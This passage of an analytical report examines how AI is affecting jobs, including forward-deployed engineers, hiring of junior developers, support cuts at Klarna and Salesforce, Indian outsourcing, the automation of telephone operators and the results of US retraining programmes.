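| Engineer who builds and maintains software for the customer | 60% | 70–90% |
| Sales or solutions engineer under a new name | 30% | 30–40% |
| Builder of tools for the employer's own sales and marketing staff | 10% | not stated |

About 40 per cent of the adverts therefore use the title for other work, and about 60 per cent are for the job that made it famous, building software at a customer. If the proportions were the same in April 2026, about 3,200 of Indeed's 5,330 adverts were for that job.

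Bloomberry argues that these builders differ from solutions engineers because their work starts when the customer signs the contract, which is when a solutions engineer moves on to the next sale. This timing doesn't distinguish them from implementation consultants, whose work also starts after the sale. Bloomberry adds that none of the builders' adverts mentions a sales quota, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Bloomberry had already put the jobs with quotas into the sales group.

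The best argument that forward-deployed engineers differ from consultants is that they improve the product as well as install it. In 2025 Orosz interviewed engineers at OpenAI and Ramp, a financial software company, who built things for customers and also contributed code to their employer's platform. In *The Pulse* in May 2026, however, Orosz thought the job would soon be indistinguishable from that of a solutions architect or consultant.

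The reason was a change in who employs these engineers. OpenAI had announced a separate company, with $4 billion from private equity firms, to put its AI into businesses, and that company was buying a British firm with 150 forward-deployed engineers. Anthropic was planning a similar venture with Blackstone and other investors. Engineers in these companies will have less contact with the people who build the models. Orosz guesses from the wording of a Google advert that the job at Google is about a quarter coding, half connecting systems and a quarter meetings. Two engineers told Orosz they were disappointed by the job, and another quit after four weeks because it was ordinary IT services work. These are few cases, and Orosz writes mainly for software engineers, who may be harder to please than people who already work as consultants.

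American statisticians would probably count most of the builders as software developers, since they write software, and the sales group as sales engineers, who already have their own occupational code. Forward-deployed engineers come from several careers. Of 100 whose LinkedIn profiles Bloomberry read, 45 had been software engineers, 22 solutions engineers or architects, 15 data specialists, 10 consultants, and 8 founders or early employees of start-ups. On this evidence, the job is a broader version of software development in which one person also does the consulting and some of the project management.

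How long the forward deployed engineer's job lasts depends partly on customers. *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, an essay from the online school DeepLearning.AI, says clients worry that a vendor's engineers will tie them to its product when nobody knows which AI service will be best in a year. The writer's own organisations hire far more AI engineers, who build applications with AI models, than forward deployed engineers. The writer expects the AI engineer's job to split into specialised ones as it matures. If it does, some new occupations may come from a job that Vu and Oppenlaender found too varied to compare with others.

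### Developers by seniority

Far more people work as ordinary developers, and their prospects depend on age and experience. In the 2025 version of their study of ADP payrolls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown.

Hiring has picked up since. Adverts for software developers on Indeed rose by 14 per cent in the year to April 2026, and more than 47 per cent of them mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). For every 100 adverts in April 2025 there were 114 a year later, and about 60 of those did not mention AI. The number of adverts that don't mention AI has therefore fallen, unless at least 40 of the original 100 already did. Most of the growth is probably in developer jobs that now include AI, which fits Nordfors's finding that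 AI skills have spread through existing careers.

Most of the new adverts are for experienced people. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm, used software to classify adverts by seniority based on the responsibilities and training they describe, rather than on job title alone.

| Adverts on Indeed, 2026 | Entry-level | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 46% | 40% | 14% |
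| Software development | 4.5% | 26.2% | 69.3% |

Software development has the highest senior share of any sector, but most of this imbalance is older than ChatGPT, so AI can't explain it. In technology as a whole, the senior share rose by only about 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. If technology's entry-level share started at between 5 and 6 per cent, as the software figure suggests, the entry-level share of openings fell by nearly a fifth.

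Indeed Hiring Lab does not attribute the shift to AI alone. It mentions the same alternative explanations as the payroll research, including remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic.

### More code than anyone can release

Companies might want senior developers because AI has moved the difficult part of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise.

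This is a good result for AI, with two qualifications. Developers told to double their number of changes may split their work into smaller ones, which raises the count without producing more software. And because the number of changes doubled while the share that were faulty stayed the same, there are twice as many faulty changes to find and undo.

Doubling the number of code changes also doubles the work of reviewing them. If each developer submits five changes a week and each change takes a colleague half an hour to review, developers spend an average of two and a half hours a week on reviews. At ten changes, they spend five hours, unless they review less carefully or AI does some of the reviewing.

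Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a larger gap between writing code and finishing software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The table shows the number of changes per week for an invented team whose output matches those figures.

| | Before AI | AI writes code | AI writes code, and the firm doubles its reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes written | 10 | 28 | 28 |
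| Most the team can review | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Most the team can test and release | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Changes released | 10 | 13 | 16 |

AI moves the slowest stage from writing code to reviewing it, and 15 finished changes a week wait or go to waste. If the firm doubles the number of reviewers, releases rise by only three a week, because testing and release become the slowest stage. Each bottleneck is a reason to hire people who can clear it. Reviewers have to know how a change will affect the rest of a large system, so a firm in this position would want experienced developers and have less use for beginners who write simple changes. Forward-deployed engineers clear another bottleneck by getting the finished product working for customers.

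These jobs would shrink if AI learned to review and release code reliably. They also depend on customers wanting more software, which the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang gives reason to doubt, since downloads did not rise in line with releases. Levie says Box has not slowed its recruitment of engineers and is hiring more of them because it can now build many more features. That makes sense for a company whose customers will pay for the features. If the same developers can release 30 per cent more software but customers want no more than before, a firm needs 23 per cent fewer developers (1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23).

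### Customer support at Klarna and Salesforce

Customer support has had the clearest job cuts. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) uses the Swedish payments company Klarna as a warning to Indian firms. In February 2024 Klarna and OpenAI announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, which Klarna said was the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said its cost-cutting had gone too far and lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

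Klarna's first figures work out to about 3,300 conversations a month for each agent, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. Agents can answer several chats at once, but most of the conversations must have been short and simple, which suggests that AI had taken over the easier part of the job. Klarna later recruited people to handle disputes, complicated cases and customers who asked for a person, while AI kept the routine questions.

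The reversal was therefore partial. In November 2025 Klarna raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of 853 agents. The new support jobs also differ from the old ones, because Klarna offered flexible remote work on what it called an "Uber-style" model. The people who remain specialise in harder cases, as accounting clerks did, but probably without the steadier pay.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made deeper cuts and has not reversed them. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He also said Salesforce would hire no additional developers or service agents in its 2026 financial year, but would hire more salespeople because demand had grown, according to Fortune (2026).

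Salesforce has also committed to a team of 1,000 forward-deployed engineers. Even if all 1,000 were additional posts, they would replace only a quarter of the lost support jobs, and the work requires people who can write software. Some of the engineers already worked at Salesforce. A profile published by the company describes Sarah Khalid, a "success architect" for three years who became a forward-deployed engineer after Salesforce restructured her team.

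### Who gains from each story

Nearly all of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. Box earns money from AI features, and its shares fell about 7 per cent in the first five months of 2026 because investors feared AI would replace its software. The claim that AI is making Box grow reassures investors, customers and staff. Investors can check the size of its workforce, but they have only Levie's word that AI caused the growth.

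Pandemic hiring may explain much of the contrast between Box and its rivals, since a company that did not overhire has fewer people to dismiss, whatever AI can do. Box's workforce grew by 20 per cent between 2019 and 2022, while some of its peers doubled or tripled theirs and have since cut thousands of jobs.

Companies that cut staff also benefit from attributing the cuts to AI, which is why critics speak of "AI washing". Orosz notes that Meta, which Huang names among the companies that laid off workers in the name of AI, cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026 while its revenue and profits were at record levels. Indeed had counted fewer adverts than that for forward-deployed engineers the month before.

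Sellers of AI can profit from stories about job cuts as well as hiring. Salesforce sells AI agents that answer customers' questions, so shrinking its own support department advertises them. OpenAI had the same interest in Klarna's announcement about 700 human agents. Siemiatkowski's later admission deserves more weight than either announcement because it undercut a claim Klarna had made publicly a year earlier.

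### India's IT and outsourcing firms

People in India do much of the support and software work that Western companies buy. Ravindran and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, report that India's largest IT firms added a combined net total of only 17 employees in the nine months to December 2025. They interpret this as a sharp contraction in demand for beginners, which may be right, since these firms have traditionally recruited very large numbers of graduates each year. But the net figure combines arrivals and departures at every level, so it doesn't by itself show that juniors lost out or that AI was the cause.

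The case for displacement is more detailed for call centres. AI voice agents increasingly handle password resets, order queries and payment reminders, which don't require the most advanced models. Ravindran and colleagues compared published estimates of the cost per minute.

| Who takes the call | Rupees per minute |
|---|---|
| Indian call-centre agent, including office and management costs | 8–20 |
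| AI voice service run by a supplier | 4–9 |
| Cheapest AI voice service, without set-up or support | 0.4–2 |

They conclude that a person costs four or five times as much as a managed AI service, but their own ranges suggest about twice as much, and the cheapest agents cost less than the most expensive AI. Several of the estimates also come from companies that sell voice AI. Simple calls would still move to AI if it cost half as much as a person, but higher AI prices could remove that advantage. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves. At 85 rupees to the dollar, $3 would buy between 13 and 32 minutes of an Indian agent's time.

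Ravindran and colleagues argue that AI rarely replaces a whole job and that companies have to redesign every job it affects. Their examples range from car inspectors, who now interpret the defects that scanners flag, to sewer workers, who can operate a robot from outside the manhole. They say they chose these cases to illustrate a classification, so the cases can't show how common redesign is compared with dismissal. They also explain how redesign can end in a lost job. When AI takes most of the recurring work, a firm may give the few remaining tasks to a specialist who handles them occasionally, and no longer need anyone in the original job.

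India also has new AI jobs. A government roadmap projects up to 4 million over five years if the country invests heavily in training. The counts so far are much smaller. Rediff reports that Coforge, a mid-sized IT services company, has 20 forward-deployed engineers and wants 100 by March 2027, and that 250 to 270 such posts are open nationwide.

Ravindran and colleagues outline a career path in which call-centre workers start with routine calls, move on to difficult ones, then check the quality of AI's answers, design its conversations and finally supervise operations. Beginners could learn by correcting AI instead of taking simple calls. The researchers leave open whether firms will pay to create this path or will simply hire fewer beginners.

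## Whether displaced workers reach the new jobs

A call-centre worker whose employer will not pay for such a career path has to look for work elsewhere. Total employment is a poor guide to what that person will find. Suppose 100 clerks in a town lose their jobs in the same year that employers create 100 new ones. Forty of the new jobs are for hospital technologists, who need about two years of training. Thirty are on a data-centre site 200 miles away. The other 30 are nearby and suit anyone with office experience, but school leavers and people who already have jobs take half of them. Total employment recovers, but only 15 of the clerks have moved straight into a new job.

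Training could help clerks get the hospital jobs, and a relocation grant could help them move for the distant jobs. Neither helps when a nearby employer hires a younger applicant instead. Displaced clerks are also at a disadvantage because new kinds of work have tended to appear in cities with many graduates and to go to educated people.

### The telephone operators

The switch from telephone operators to dialling is the best-documented case of a technology removing most of a large occupation. In 1920 operators were about 2 per cent of the American female workforce, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until mechanical exchanges let customers dial for themselves. Each exchange switched over in a few minutes after years of preparation. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles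 away, kept its operators until 1939.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to measure the effects across 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The number of young white American-born women working as operators, the group AT&T mostly hired, fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a switch. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry still rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the network was growing, then fell to 153,000 by 1940.

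Historians usually cannot follow women between censuses because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the website FamilySearch to find about 27,000 operators again ten years later. They compared these women with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that had switched and cities that had not. The table gives the effect of a switch in percentage points, by the operator's age at the start of the decade. Figures with an asterisk could be due to chance.

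| Ten years later | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| In any paid work | −2.8* | −3.2* | −7.5 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before, if working | +6.2* | +18.6 | +6.1* |

These effects look small beside a fall of 50 to 80 per cent because most operators left within a few years anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, according to AT&T's internal memos, and only about a quarter of operators in cities that had not switched were still in the job a decade later. The women who would have stayed lost the most. Among those aged 26 and over, the fall in paid work was more than half as large as the fall in operators' jobs, which suggests many of them never found another job or gave up looking.

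The operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those they would otherwise have reached. That figure uses the typical pay of each occupation in 1940, so it doesn't capture any pay cut within an occupation. The censuses also don't show what happened between them. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, often after a period of unemployment and at lower wages. The other 27 apparently had no job.

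The family trees may also introduce bias, since people mostly build them for their own ancestors. Women who never had children are probably underrepresented, and they may have depended more on their wages. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace, but they could adjust only for what the census recorded at the start.

### The women who never became operators

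Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share who worked, and no change in how many married or stayed in school. The next table shows how the occupations of young working women changed, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49* | +0.55 |
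| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Typing and secretarial work paid about as much as operating a switchboard, while restaurant work paid less. The youngest women therefore did somewhat worse than they would have as operators, and those in their early twenties did about as well.

Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain the extra jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch. The young women do not seem to have pushed other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work either. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which supports the creation view. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers, for instance, may already have wanted stenographers but had been competing with the telephone company for the same women.

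The evidence for a full recovery is imprecise. The switch removed operators' jobs held by 0.66 per cent of young women in these cities. The estimated change in the share of young women working was +0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the data do not quite exclude the possibility that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The wage data are even less precise, and are consistent with a 10 per cent rise or fall.

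Recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after a switch to mechanical dialing in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and manufacturing cities, where most jobs were for men, adjusted less well. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the young white women who would have become operators probably had more alternatives than most women.

Feigenbaum and Gross expected automating today's jobs to take longer than converting a telephone exchange to mechanical switching, which would give people more time to choose other careers. That was reasonable in 2024, but AI's recent progress makes it less safe to assume. AI can also do much of the typing and office work that would-be operators took up instead. Mechanical exchanges did the most harm to women already working as operators, whereas the burden now seems to fall on people starting their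 careers, since American firms that adopt AI have so far mainly cut junior hiring.

### When the job returns with new requirements

A displaced worker can end up worse off even if their old occupation recovers. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skills listed in nearly all American online job adverts to measure how much each occupation had changed. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after people lose a job.

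*Technological change and the consequences of job loss* argues that employers create new posts in the worker's old occupation but ask for skills the worker never learned. The worker then moves to a lower-paid occupation where the old skills are still useful. A summary for general readers, published under the same title, attributes this result to people who leave the occupations that changed most. If one bookkeeping post were lost and another created, a count of jobs would show no change.

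Braxton and Taska's results suggest that changes within occupations are a large part of what makes losing a job so expensive, which makes the specialisation view less comforting. An accounting clerk who stays with the same firm can learn new software at work, but one whose firm closes has to know it already when looking for another job.

AI might have the opposite effect if it lowers the skill that jobs require. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and include it in a model where workers have five kinds of skill. These skills grow when workers do tasks slightly beyond their current ability, and changing occupation has a cost. They estimated the model from the careers of Americans in the survey that Freund and Mann used, then asked language models how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task.

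In the model's middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the gap between high and low earners narrows by 24 per cent, because less skilled people can compete for jobs that used to be closed to them. Administrative occupations such as financial clerk shrink, while construction and manufacturing grow. When the model includes the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the gap still narrows by 15 per cent but average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent.

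Simplifying an occupation's tasks makes it easier for workers to move into it but reduces what they gain by moving. In the model, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those where relative pay falls most, as happened to inventory clerks. Workers also learn less from simple tasks, so average skills decline. Gains vary most among older workers, some of whom happen to have skills that stay valuable.

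The model probably understates how hard it is for workers to move to new jobs. Its labour market is perfectly competitive and wages adjust until supply matches demand, so it is poorly suited to describing a clerk who applies for jobs for a year without success. The telephone operators aged 26 and over had that kind of difficulty.

### What retraining achieves

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act is the main public source of retraining in the United States, and pays for courses ranging from nursing to data analysis. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matches each person who took these courses between 2012 and 2023 with a similar person who received only help finding a job, and compares their earnings in the three quarters after leaving the programme.

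Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, who had previously earned roughly $44,000 a year, earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched workers. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. People who trained for highly exposed occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than the average for those who came from highly exposed occupations. In the newer version of the paper, with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute most of this to people moving into less exposed work, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

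The researchers classified occupations as "AI-intensive" by how suitable their tasks were for machine learning, using ratings from 2017. By that measure cashiers and customer service representatives do AI-intensive work, so the lower return to such work does not mean that AI skills pay badly. The least exposed occupations among the trainees included movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025), so moving to a less exposed occupation does not necessarily mean getting a better job.

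The estimated gains may be too high. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who would have done well anyway, although the two groups had similar earnings beforehand. Only 22 per cent of training records included the occupation codes the researchers needed. Most of the gain came from recent years, when employers were short of staff and more willing to hire newly trained people. Hiring in the United States had stalled by November 2026, so people finishing a course now can probably expect smaller gains.

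Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a gloomier conclusion from about 23 million records of the same programme. They scored each person from −1 to 1, based half on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involved less routine work. The median score was 0.01. About 27 per cent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy think many of the pay rises came from people recovering from an unusually bad period.

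The two results are compatible, because only about 5 per cent of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records received any training. Most of the rest got help with job search, as the comparison group in the other study did. Training may work fairly well for the few who get it, while the programme as a whole moves hardly anyone to safer work. Jacobs and Canedy had no comparison group, but because they left out people who had no job afterwards, their average probably makes the programme look better than it was.

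The measure of routine work suits past automation better than AI. Under it, a cashier who becomes a paralegal would count as a success, even though language models do paralegal work well.

### Which exposed workers could adapt

Some displaced workers would need little help. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 300 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent of the workforce studied, have high exposure and low capacity, and most of them work in clerical and administrative support.

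An earlier version put the vulnerable group at 6.1 million workers, 86 per cent of them women. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) summarise that version for the Brookings Institution in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. They list limited savings, advanced age, few local opportunities and narrow skills as the main reasons for low capacity to adapt.

The number of exposed workers below the median rose only from 10.6 million to 10.8 million between the two versions, so the fall in the low-capacity group from 6.1 million to 3.3 million probably reflects a stricter definition of low capacity more than any new finding about workers. About 7.5 million people now sit between the two groups that the economists emphasise, and the figures in the abstract don't show how they would fare.

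The scores are also averages for whole occupations, and they rank workers against one another. If one firm closes, a lawyer with savings and a wide network is better placed than a filing clerk. But if AI reduced demand for lawyers everywhere, thousands of well-placed lawyers would compete for the same openings, and their high capacity to adapt would mostly mean that they could afford a longer search.

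### McKinsey's 11 million

In McKinsey's forecast, Ramírez and colleagues expect automation to reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million American jobs over the next decade, and growth to add more than 40 million. They assume that most of this adjustment will take place within occupations, which leaves an estimated 11 million people who may have to change occupation.

These figures come from a consultancy's model, as a note in the report makes clear, and they depend heavily on several assumptions. The model assumes that the population ages, which reduces the number of workers and raises demand for care, that living standards rise, and that spending on AI and infrastructure stays high. The 40 million also includes jobs that AI is assumed to create but that nobody can yet describe, so the model assumes part of what proponents of the creation view need to prove. If those jobs failed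 to appear, or AI did them, more people would have to move and fewer jobs would be available to them.

McKinsey rates each possible move on four conditions: demand in the new occupation, overlap in skills, pay, and the time needed to get any legally required credentials. Applying its shares to the 11 million gives these rough numbers.

| Route to a growing occupation | What it involves | Workers |
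|---|---|---|
| Direct | Little or no retraining and no loss of income | 1.6 million |
| Winding | More new skills, or a pay cut | 4 million |
| Unpaved | Large gaps in skills, lower pay or extra credentials | Just over 5 million |

More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60 per cent of the growing employment is in the highest-paid two-fifths. Displaced workers would therefore have to move into better-paid jobs, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Hospitals are already short of CT technologists, for example, but a displaced billing clerk cannot apply without the required qualification. Some of these barriers would be easy to remove because they are only company preferences, but changing a licensing law requires legislation.

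The four conditions do not include distance, so even a direct route could lead to a job in another state. Public training is also far too small to support eleven million moves in a decade, or 1.1 million a year. According to Jacobs and Canedy, around 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers.

### Staying in the occupation or leaving it

For someone whose tasks are disappearing, moving to a specialised version of the same job is usually easier than moving to a different occupation, because they keep most of their skills and often the same employer and pay. But the number of these jobs is limited. After the switch, telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls, and they gave this harder work to experienced staff. Only about one in eight displaced operators moved to another job in the industry. In the imaginary accounts office, 100 clerks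 competed for only 20 specialised posts.

Staying in the occupation also suits only some workers. In Freund and Mann's projections, the workers who lose are those whose strength was the automated task. For example, a fast, accurate invoice clerk who dislikes arguing with suppliers may do worse as an exceptions specialist than in a different line of work.

A new occupation has room for more people but costs more to enter. Trainees in the study by Hyman and colleagues spent one or two quarters longer in the programme than the people they were matched with. Someone who gave up $11,000 a quarter in pay during that time and then earned $1,470 a quarter more would need about two to four years to recover the lost pay. With the newer figure of a $3,000 gain, it would take one to two years. The cost is lower for people who had no job to give up or who worked part-time while they trained. But the researchers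 followed earnings for only three quarters, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts long enough to make up for the lost pay. A 60-year-old also has much less time to benefit than a 30-year-old, and Jacobs and Canedy found that success became less common with age.

Apprenticeships avoid much of this cost because the trainee earns a wage and already has an employer who wants the skill. They had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data, though employers choose their apprentices and probably pick the most promising applicants. Apprenticeships made up 2 per cent of the training under the Act in 2023–24.
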